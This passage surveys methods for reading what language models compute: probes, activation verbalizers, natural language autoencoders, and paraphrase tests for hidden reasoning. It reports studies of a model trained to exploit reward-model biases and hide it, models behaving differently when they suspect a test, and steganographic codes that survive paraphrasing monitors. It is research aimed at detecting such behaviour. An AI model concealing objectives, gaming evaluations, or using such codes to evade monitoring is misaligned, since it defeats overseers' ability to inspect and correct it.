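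A probe can find information in a model's activations without showing exactly where it came from. The model computes its activations from the prompt and the text so far, so by the data processing inequality they can't hold any information that the prompt and text together lack. But the information might come mostly from the prompt, which the reader may not have. Or the model may have done a calculation that made the information usable, which a person with only the words would have to repeat. A probe shows that somebody with the model's weights and plenty of labelled examples could get the answer, but human readers usually have neither.

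A probe on a model's activations can also outscore text-only methods when the activations hold no more useful information than the text. In the self-deletion task, a user keeps telling Gemma that its answer to a simple puzzle is wrong, and the prompt gives Gemma a command to delete itself if it gets frustrated. As Gemma's replies grow more desperate, the reader predicts whether it will use the command in its next reply. Two kinds of probe scored well above every text-only method on g-mean², but their AUROC was similar to that of GPT-5.2 with confidence ratings. GPT-5.2 ranked the conversations about as well as the probes did, but scored lower on g-mean² because its threshold for predicting deletion was poorly placed.

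GPT-5.2 was better than the linear probe and the word-frequency classifier at telling whether a chain of thought was longer than Qwen's average for that problem, even though the researchers had matched the relatively long and relatively short examples for word count. The researchers suggest that a language model can predict what a reasonable solution would look like and compare the chain of thought with it. An evaluator who had tried only the two weaker classifiers might have wrongly concluded that the chain of thought didn't contain this information.

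A probe can also fail on new data because the scale of what it predicts has changed. To measure Qwen's uncertainty, the researchers interrupted it after each sentence, made it answer, and calculated the entropy of its probabilities for the options. The best probe explained 42 per cent of the variance in entropy on familiar data, but on new data it did worse than always predicting the average. Typical entropy was about 0.03 on one new set of questions and 0.45 on another. A probe that had learned one range would predict inaccurate values on both sets, even if it could still distinguish higher uncertainty from lower.

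A classifier may also succeed by detecting something other than what the task is named after. In the sycophancy task, a crude baseline that used only the model's indecision reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new data, which is competitive with the best methods. Those methods may therefore be detecting indecision too. If a person fails to tell deference from honest agreement, the classifiers' scores don't prove that the text contained enough information to distinguish them.

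### Whether the text shows which steps matter

The same reasoning helps with the question Levy and colleagues left open. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, 2026) took correct solutions to hard maths problems by five reasoning models and deleted sentences until they had a short set from which the model could still reach the answer. They labelled the sentences in this set important, and sentences with little influence on the answer removable. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to distinguish important sentences from removable ones. Given equal numbers of each, Gemini was right at most about 60 per cent of the time, even when it could read all the preceding text. Probes on the reasoning models' activations were right at least 80 per cent of the time, and the accuracy of word-frequency classifiers was between Gemini's and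 the probes'.

Gemini was sometimes worse than random choice at picking out the sentences that mattered. When it chose which sentences to try deleting and in what order, more sentences remained at the end than when the researchers tried deletions in random order. This was true for all five models and both collections of problems. Similarly, people scored below chance on Qwen's texts, even though their judgments of what mattered were plausible.

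Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text alone is probably not enough to identify the important steps. But another of their results shows that the text does contain much of the information needed. They gave each model's solutions to a different model to read, and trained probes on the second model's activations to predict which steps had mattered for the first. These probes worked about as well as the original ones. The second model had only the problem and the text, so everything the probes found must have been there. An untrained reader extracts this information poorly, but a probe can extract it once any of these models has processed the text.

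This brings Gemini's failure close to an extraction failure, with two reservations. The main labels depend on a technical measure of how strongly each sentence affects later ones inside the model, and Gemini had no training in what that measure counts as important, though the researchers repeated the test with other labels as a check. The finding also doesn't carry over directly to "Okay, let's see," because a sentence the final answer depends on is different from one that prompts the next remark.

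Du and colleagues found less encouraging evidence. They counted a step as important if it changed the model's chance of reaching its original answer by more than ten percentage points, and fewer than 2 per cent of steps did. They scored readers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the steps a reader ranks highest are the important ones. Random ranking would score about 0.02. When the final answer was wrong, fine-tuned models scored about 0.3 on familiar kinds of problem, where noise in the labels limited the best possible score to about 0.6. When the answer was right, they scored at most 0.10, although the limit was at least 0.5. Increasing the fine-tuned reader from 1.7 billion to 27 billion parameters hardly helped. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the text of a correct solution may hold little usable information about which steps mattered. All the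 texts in the human experiment came from correct solutions.

The two sets of results are closer than they look, because important steps were so rare in the second. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 per cent of important steps and 80 per cent of unimportant ones. If 1.8 per cent of steps are important, then the share of its flagged steps that really are important is

(0.8 × 0.018) / (0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.982) = 0.068

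or about 7 per cent. A reader can extract a real signal and still be wrong about most of the steps it picks out. On present evidence, the text of a correct solution seems to contain part of the answer to the question of which steps mattered, and people who read it in the ordinary way get very little of that part.

### Answers that the model rarely gives

For some questions about a chain of thought, there is no good evidence that the text contains the answer. In the atypical-answer task, the reader gets the chain of thought from one run and has to judge whether that run's answer is the model's common one or its rare one. For example, Qwen3-32B answers yes in 77 per cent of runs when asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting. Ivanova and colleagues ran each question at least 200 times and kept those where the rarer answer made up 10 to 33 per cent of the total. They then used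 equal numbers of common and rare cases from each question, matched for length.

Most methods scored between 0.25 and 0.41 on g-mean², and on a new kind of question they did only slightly better than guessing. We would expect this if the information were absent. A reader can often see which way the reasoning leans, but also needs to know how often other runs lean the same way, and a single run may contain no information about that. Asking another model what it would do doesn't help much either. GPT-5.2 was given each dilemma fifty times, and its answers didn't closely match Qwen's majority.

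A faint signal and weak methods would also produce this result. The classifiers learned from only 61 questions, which is few if the signs of an unusual answer vary between dilemmas. Ivanova and colleagues mention both possibilities and say they aren't confident that the text and activations hold the information. Until some method succeeds at this task, a person's failure doesn't show that the text contains information that is hard to read.

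The design of the reported-confidence task leaves the reader without part of the information. Qwen reasons about a dilemma, replies, and then rates its confidence from 1 to 10. When it gives the rating, its context includes the reply but no longer the reasoning. The reader sees the reasoning but not the reply, and so has to guess what the reply was and how it affected the rating. No method scored above 0.48, even on familiar data. The researchers consider the design a limitation and plan to fix it.

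### Results with newer readers

The GPT-5.2 results date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as readers. One of their tasks, similar to the atypical-answer task, was to predict from a single run how often the model would give the same answer again. They compared the readers with a forecaster, a copy of the model under study fine-tuned on many runs labelled with the true rates. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and about 0 for guessing. On runs by a small Qwen model, the forecaster scored 0.74, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6.

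They also trained forecasters without the chain of thought. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the correlation was 0.57 when the forecasters saw the prompt, reasoning and answer, but 0.32 when they saw only the prompt and answer. The reasoning therefore holds information about how repeatable the answer is, and the two general-purpose readers got little of it. Without the training, OLMo did worse than either of them at reading its own reasoning.

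This makes it more likely that the atypical-answer task is solvable, but doesn't prove it. Some problems are harder than others, so a forecaster can do well by noticing from the reasoning that the model is struggling. That shortcut is much less useful in the atypical-answer task, because common and rare answers come from the same questions in equal numbers.

In Levy and colleagues' other main task, the reader predicts how much the answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. The best forecaster scored 0.72 with the reasoning and 0.71 without it, so nearly everything it used was in the prompt and the answer. They nevertheless write that removing the reasoning hurts performance substantially on both tasks. The forecaster also beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on this task, but that isn't evidence that those models missed anything in the chain of thought.

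The newer readers came closest to the trained forecasters at judging whether the model's answer depended on a hint in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77, above the 0.73 of a forecaster trained directly on that task and just below the 0.80 of one trained first on the prompt-removal task. GPT-5.4 scored 0.67. The readers were given the hint, which makes this task easier than detecting the hint's influence from the reasoning alone.

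*Speculative Probing* (2026) reports that a newer reader, GPT-5.4-mini, did poorly when asked whether a chain of thought was going round in circles. On a set with equal numbers of yes and no cases, it was right 51.5 per cent of the time, while trained probes were right 87 to 89 per cent of the time. The answer was certainly in the text, because the labels came from the full-sized GPT-5.4, which had read the same chains of thought and applied its own standard. The small model's score is therefore evidence of a weak reader or an unclear question, not of an unreadable chain of thought.

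## What readers of translated activations learn

Using a verbalizer to translate activations for readers adds two sources of error to the test. The verbalizer may omit information that the activation contains, so readers can't find it. It may also supply an answer from its own training, so readers get a question right even though the activation didn't determine the answer.

### How verbalizers work

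Patchscopes is the simplest of these methods because it needs no training. As Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a researcher runs the target model (the model under study) on some text and saves the activation at the last token. The researcher then gives a second copy of the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of that copy's activations with the saved one. If the original text was about Paris, the second copy may complete the sentence with "Paris".

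Other methods train the second model, called a verbalizer, to interpret activations. LatentQA is a dataset of questions about activations, with answers known from the conversations that produced them. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user has asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives activations from that conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. It should answer that the assistant presents paradoxes of this kind. Verbalizers trained this way usually receive activations from every token position at one layer, whereas Patchscopes uses a single position.

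Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), extend this training to about a million examples. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe adds yes-or-no classification tasks and practice at predicting the tokens before or after an activation. The resulting model accepts any question about an activation. Training one for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip.

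These trained verbalizers all learn from answers that researchers already have, so their training covers only the kinds of content that researchers can label. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, avoid this. An autoencoder of this type has two modules, both built from copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor sees only z and tries to reproduce h. If R(z) is its attempt, the reconstruction loss is

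L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the average squared distance between the original vector and the attempt. The reconstructor learns to make this smaller, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help.

The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gets this down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

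The loss does not require descriptions that people can understand. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. They therefore first trained both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions stayed readable, and paraphrasing them lowered the FVE only slightly.

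### Right answers from somewhere else

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers need activations. They used six categories of factual questions from earlier work on verbalizers. For example, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same kind of model the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the six categories for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Ministral.

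| Method | What it receives besides the question | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | Activations at every position of one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The scoring was lenient toward Patchscopes, because the researchers pasted each activation into every layer of the second model in turn and counted the question as correct if any resulting answer was right. The trained verbalizer did beat the baseline on some categories. On Llama 3, it named an athlete's sport 84 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the baseline. Some of that lead may come from the verbalizer's shorter answers, since only the first 20 tokens counted and the baseline tends to be wordy.

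A verbalizer could reach these scores by recovering the text from the activations and then answering from general knowledge. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. Given the activations at every position, this model recovered example phrases such as "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" word for word. Given only one activation, it recovered the general meaning but changed the date to September 23. The researchers then gave the text recovered from all positions to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the questions. The Llama model's average score over the six categories was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer using activations from the same layer, though the verbalizer did better on the two categories about athletes.

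This shows that a verbalizer could succeed by this shortcut, called text inversion, but doesn't prove that any verbalizer does. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes text inversion as the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language. The objection also applies to an autoencoder, because copying out the input would help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that their descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but they point out that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer texts used in training.

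In their other experiments, Li and colleagues gave the target and the verbalizer different knowledge. They invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a Llama model on biographies of them. In one version they shuffled the attributes, so that Mohammad Aziz came from France instead of Pakistan. They then gave the target the text "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to name his country.

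For these shuffled people, the verbalizer trained on LatentQA named the country that the target had learned 3 per cent of the time and the original, more stereotypical country 94 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was answering from its own knowledge. That is likely, but the target also started as an ordinary Llama model and may still have associated these names with the original countries.

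The reverse arrangement gives a cleaner result. The verbalizer had learned about a set of people with made-up names, countries and foods, and the target had not. A faithful verbalizer should have got everything wrong, since the target had no information about these people. The trained verbalizer was right 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute, and those correct answers can only have come from the verbalizer itself.

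When the target had learned about the made-up people and the verbalizer hadn't, every verbalizer scored zero on all six attributes. Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned the facts, and it completed sentences about the people correctly 50 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. But, as with the secret-keeping models, the facts may not have been in the activations, which came from sentences such as "My name is Thexyx Wyryx". A model can process that sentence without retrieving Thexyx's favourite food, so the zero scores don't prove that verbalizers can't extract knowledge they don't share.

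In a follow-up with 200 made-up people, the researchers trained probes on the target's activations, which identified the attributes of new people 18 to 38 per cent of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time if there were ten equally common answers, and more often if there were fewer or some were more common than others. The probe results are therefore some evidence that the activations contained a little of the information, and the zero scores are at most a weak case of extraction failure.

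A fair test of a translated activation requires that the information be in the activation and that the reader be unable to get it from the input text or from what the verbalizer already knows. To check the second condition, the evaluator needs a baseline that gets the same inputs as the verbalizer except the activation. Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the target model and the verbalizer would answer differently, and checking whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it gets the target's activations.

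Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for questions that the text-only baseline answers badly. They had Qwen3-8B judge the first language of people who wrote essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period when a piece of prose was written. Qwen saw either the text itself or an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations at a few points in the text. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for nearly all of them.

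The descriptions gave usable information about the writer's first language to a reader that couldn't infer it from the text, or wouldn't state it. A stronger reader had much less to gain, since Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Qwen also may not have worked out the first language itself. The verbalizer might have recovered telltale phrasing from the activations and inferred the language from that.

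### Wrong answers with several explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on five tasks where they knew the answers in advance and had reason to expect particular information in an activation. Bazzani and Mossing describe one in which the model reads roughly thirty multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marks the right answer in some transcripts and always marks a wrong one in others, and the autoencoder's description of the activation should reveal which.

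Scores on all five tasks rose during training for each of three Claude models, but some of the gains were small. On the Classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers suggest that the information might be absent from the chosen activation, that the evaluation might be noisy, or that the content might be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer. Only the last explanation would be evidence that the activation is hard to read.

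A probe that scored 99 per cent on new examples of the same activations would show that the activations held most of the answers missing from the descriptions. The five tasks also don't prevent the reader from getting the answer elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input would probably do very well on all of them, so they use the tasks only to compare autoencoders with one another.

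Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, compared it with probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The activations therefore contained information about those classes that the descriptions didn't convey. A description can identify an activation and still omit what a reader wants to know about it.

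Bazzani and Mossing get further evidence from how scores change during training. They trained twelve autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, using four versions of the method, and tested each repeatedly over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, then diverged.

Scores for judging the period of a piece of prose rose early and later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the activations still held the information, but the descriptions dropped it in favor of details that helped reconstruction more. This is good evidence of an extraction failure in the later descriptions. The verbalizer's only input is the activation, so if an early version could report the period, the activation must have contained clues to it.

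On another task, scores hardly changed after the first 100 rounds, whatever changes the researchers made to the method. In this task, Qwen sees 30 questions with a square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, the description has to show whether the square caused the mistake. The researchers check this by asking the question again without the square. They conclude that the square caused the mistake if Qwen now answers correctly, and that it didn't if Qwen repeats the mistake.

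Bazzani and Mossing think that the activations may contain little information about this, because the question is about what Qwen would have done with a different prompt, and Qwen doesn't need to compute that to answer. They cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. People had a similar problem identifying which earlier sentence in a chain of thought had led to "Wait, is that right?" A flat score is weaker evidence than a fall, though, since all four versions of the method might miss the same information.

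The verbalizer's scores kept rising for most of the training, both for concepts that the researchers had planted in the activations and for the words that secret-keeping models conceal. It was probably still learning to report them. An evaluator who tested it after 100 rounds would have recorded many failures that longer training would remove.

An activation oracle's failures can also come from the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and the oracle's ability to turn it into the intended answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that scores shifted by as much as 10 per cent with simple rewordings, such as asking whether the assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern rather than why it gave that answer. Some of their oracles ignored a question about hints and tried to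 reproduce the preceding text, as their earlier training had taught them to do. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

### Reading the wrong layer

In an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the choice of layer determined whether the autoencoder revealed the most important concept. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these systems, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

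An AI agent then investigated the model. It won if it discovered that the model represented its own behaviour as exploiting known biases, which is harder than noticing that the model put chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found this described in the autoencoder's output as an instance of known reward-model biases.

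That autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the network. When autoencoders were trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, their output often included particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea of reward models that connects them.

An evaluator who tried only the later layer could mistake the concept's absence for an extraction failure. They would know from the training that the model had learned about reward-model bias, and would see readers fail to find it, but the layer might no longer contain it. Once the model has used its knowledge of reward models to decide on chocolate, it might pass only the decision on to later layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues, who had searched the same model with a different tool, also failed to find the concept in later layers. The two failures make absence more likely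 but don't prove it, since both tools could miss the concept if the later layers stored it in an unfamiliar form.

The successful readings raise the opposite worry. The researchers built the autoencoder from the target, so the verbalizer started with the same training on the Oxford study. It might have detected only a recipe with chocolate in the activation and added the study from that training. This matters a great deal for a test of what one activation contains, but hardly at all for an auditor, because the target also learned anything the verbalizer could add this way. The result from the later layer is some reassurance. If those autoencoders were also built from the target, they started with the same training, yet their output didn't mention reward models.

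Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect with content they had planted. They added a vector for a concept to Qwen's activations at layer 12 and had an autoencoder describe the activations at various layers. The autoencoder named the concept more reliably at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24, although it had been trained only on layer 24. A version that received the activations from 28 layers at once was more sensitive to the planted concepts.

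The best choice of token position depends on what the evaluator is looking for. To save time on long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described only the average. A secret-keeping model's secret word appeared in descriptions most often at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging over a longer stretch diluted it. When Qwen had invented a fact because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the false passage, so averaging helped until the stretch grew longer than the passage. An evaluator who claims that a reader failed to extract information should therefore have evidence that the information is at the layer and position the reader saw, or let the reader see many layers and positions.

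### A belief that nobody can observe

Developers want to know whether a model thinks it is being tested, because it may behave better in a test than in normal use. Evaluators have no independent record of what a model believes, so they can't mark a reader's answer right or wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed something that should affect the belief and checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction.

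The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had another language model judge whether the autoencoder's descriptions indicated awareness of a test. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent of them.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged 26 per cent of responses on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic reports less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

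For the second manipulation, the researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, as the model worked. On all six tests, adding it raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it, even where the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

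Third, they made the tests more realistic. For example, they rewrote an exam-like chemistry question as a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On eleven tests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

The agreement of all three manipulations is good evidence that the readings track something related to testing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes only that some state in the model tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, which is a narrower claim than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make. The first and third manipulations changed the text, so a verbalizer that recovered the text and recognised an exam question by itself would produce the same pattern. The second is harder to explain that way, but the vector the researchers added came from a prompt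 about testing, so it was also a planted signal. The result shows that the verbalizer can detect such a signal, but leaves some doubt about whether the model forms the same one unaided.

The figures are also no measure of how strongly a model believes that it is in a test. Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a response, small errors add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag

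1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049

or about 5 per cent of responses. The method can undercount as well. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder's descriptions indicated. Most of the 50 tokens came from other parts of a long response, but even descriptions of the tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers don't know why. The neighbouring activations may not have contained the suspicion, or the verbalizer may have missed it.

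Another approach is to question an activation oracle directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has the oracle choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", and presents the two words in each order in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer unprompted descriptions for this purpose, because a question gives an oracle a cue for guessing a plausible answer. But a description may omit what the evaluator wants to know.

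### Invented details

Autoencoders also confabulate, meaning they produce false details with no sign of doubt. One description of a passage on Korean history included the false detail that the text mentioned a particular set of royal records. The passage was about such records but never named that set. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this kind of error is typical. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training.

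A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details. Removing a true claim from a description also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

All of these checks rely on claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Evaluators most want claims about what the model is thinking, and nobody knows whether those are true as often. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded accurate statements and penalised wrong ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Even the short stage does not directly make claims about the model's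 thinking more accurate, because its marking instructions give no credit or penalty for statements about the model's inner state.

Researchers need outside evidence to check some claims in a description of a model's activations. For example, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces causes inside the network supported this.

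The researchers can also edit a description and see how the model's behavior changes. Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words such as "carrot", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although the researchers describe the edit as succeeding only about half the time. The part of the description about the rabbit was therefore connected to the plan for the rhyme. A successful edit supports only the claim it changes, and the same description also included an invented line about a white jacket.

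Developers already use these tools in safety work, despite their errors. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can improve safety now or within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. In May, Anthropic still thought autoencoders required too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read.

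## Replacing a representation with a paraphrase

The paraphrase test checks for unreadable content without using a reader or any questions. The evaluator rewrites a representation's text so that a person would say it means the same, substitutes it for the original, and compares how well the model performs with each version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest the test for representations that training has shaped both to resemble human language and to help solve problems, such as the chains of thought of current models. If a model uses only what people can read in its text, the rewrite should not change its performance.

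Suppose a model working on James's sprints writes "3 sprints, 3 times a week, makes 9 sprints". A second model could rewrite this as "three sprints on each of three days comes to nine", and the first model would continue from there, still with the 9 it needs to multiply by 60. If the first model had also been using some feature of the original wording, the paraphrase would probably destroy that feature, and the model's accuracy over many problems would fall.

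Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The benefit models got from reasoning in text did not seem to come from information in the exact wording.

### Why a drop is evidence by itself

Let T be the original text, T′ the paraphrase, and A(T) the model's accuracy when it works from T. People read the same meaning in T and T′. If the model's answers depended on the text only through that meaning, then

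A(T′) = A(T)

If A(T′) is lower than A(T) and the evaluator has ruled out innocent causes, the model was using some feature of T that T′ lacks, because nothing else changed.

If the model does worse when a paraphrase replaces the original text, the original carried something the model used. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to establish in advance that the information is present, as they would when interpreting a reader's wrong answer.

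A drop in performance doesn't reveal what the paraphrase removed. The model might have kept a running total in its punctuation, or it might only have had a harmless habit of starting each calculation on a new line. Paraphrasing one sentence at a time could show where the content was, but someone would still have to decode it. A drop also doesn't prove that people couldn't read the content, since a person who knew to look at the punctuation might work out the system quickly.

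The test is informative only on problems that the model fails without a chain of thought, because a model that works out the answer before it writes anything will do equally well with any paraphrase.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger applied the test to an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check whether the model stored extra information in its style and used it later in its reasoning. For example, the model might store information by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list.

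Stopping the model after each paragraph, paraphrasing the paragraph and letting the model continue can mix the effect of paraphrasing with the effect of dividing the reasoning into blocks. In an exploratory run, asking Claude to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its accuracy by 7 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, even without paraphrasing. Pasting in a paraphrase of the whole chain of thought doesn't work either, because most chains of thought end with the final answer, which the model could copy.

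Roger trained new models instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first paraphrased 10,000 chains of thought in which the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved maths problems correctly. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, to imitate the paraphrases, and another copy to imitate the originals. Each copy then solved MATH problems from start to finish, reasoning in the style it had learned.

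The training makes the comparison fairer. Models do best on the kind of text they were trained on, so unfamiliar wording can hurt performance even if the original wording held no hidden information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the training as light fine-tuning for both sides before the comparison. Each copy adapts to its own style, so a remaining gap is more likely to come from lost content. For the same reason, Roger told the paraphraser to use very common formatting and discarded any pair in which the paraphrase was more than 25 per cent longer or shorter than the original, which removed about a tenth of the pairs.

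The two copies did almost equally well. Roger's replies to comments on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. Each score came from a sample of 1,500 and had a standard error of about one point. Reasoning in text raised scores by more than 50 points over answering without it. In a weaker base model, counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering was no better than answering directly, so the benefit came from the text's content and not just from the extra tokens.

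Hidden reasoning could still contribute more than 1.4 points, because the paraphraser may have left some of it intact. Roger judged from the paraphrases that they must have broken at least a fifth of any link between style and content. On that assumption, hidden reasoning accounts for at most

1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points

of the 50 or more that reasoning adds. By the same calculation, a gap of 5 points in a future model would allow for 25, or about half of the benefit, and Roger would find that very concerning.

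Roger calls this a rough sketch, and the limit of 7 points is uncertain. The one-fifth is a judgement, and dividing by it multiplies the sampling error by five. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. A true gap of 4 points would then be compatible with the data, which would raise the limit to 20 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller because both copies answered the same questions. The experiment is good evidence that most of this model's mathematical reasoning did not depend on style, but it can't exclude a modest contribution from style.

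Other results show that wording can easily affect performance for reasons unrelated to hidden information. When Roger deleted 5 per cent of the words from the training texts at random, accuracy fell slightly, and at 20 per cent it fell much more. The effect did not differ significantly between the originals and the paraphrases. Rewording can also raise performance. *Shape of Thought* reports that models learned better from human-written solutions after a language model had paraphrased them into something closer to the models' own style. A paraphrase could therefore hide a loss of content by making the text easier to learn from.

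### Codes that survive a paraphrase

A paraphraser can change every sentence and still preserve a code. Suppose a model writes a numbered list whenever an equation comes next and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser swaps the two kinds of list, the kind of list still predicts whether an equation comes next. To remove the signal, the paraphraser has to use one kind throughout or choose at random. Roger tried both approaches, using rules to standardise the style and some randomness in the paraphraser's word choice.

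The Catalan program that adds ten to every number shows a more basic limitation. When it writes 24 for 14, "twenty-four" is a perfect paraphrase. A program that could read number words would subtract ten as before and pass the test, but people would still misread the number. The test can detect content that depends on wording, but not private meanings that the model attaches to the ideas themselves. Roger was more worried about codes that use private meanings, although the post's comments include a guess that current models use them as little as codes that depend on wording.

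In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested two paraphrasers on six codes for hiding information in text. The milder one failed to remove the hidden information for five of the six codes. The more aggressive one weakened the codes but also damaged meaning that mattered for the task in 12 to 24 per cent of the texts, depending on the code. With a stronger paraphraser, unchanged performance is therefore better evidence that the model wasn't relying on hidden information, but a drop is weaker evidence that it was, because the paraphrase may have damaged the ordinary meaning too.

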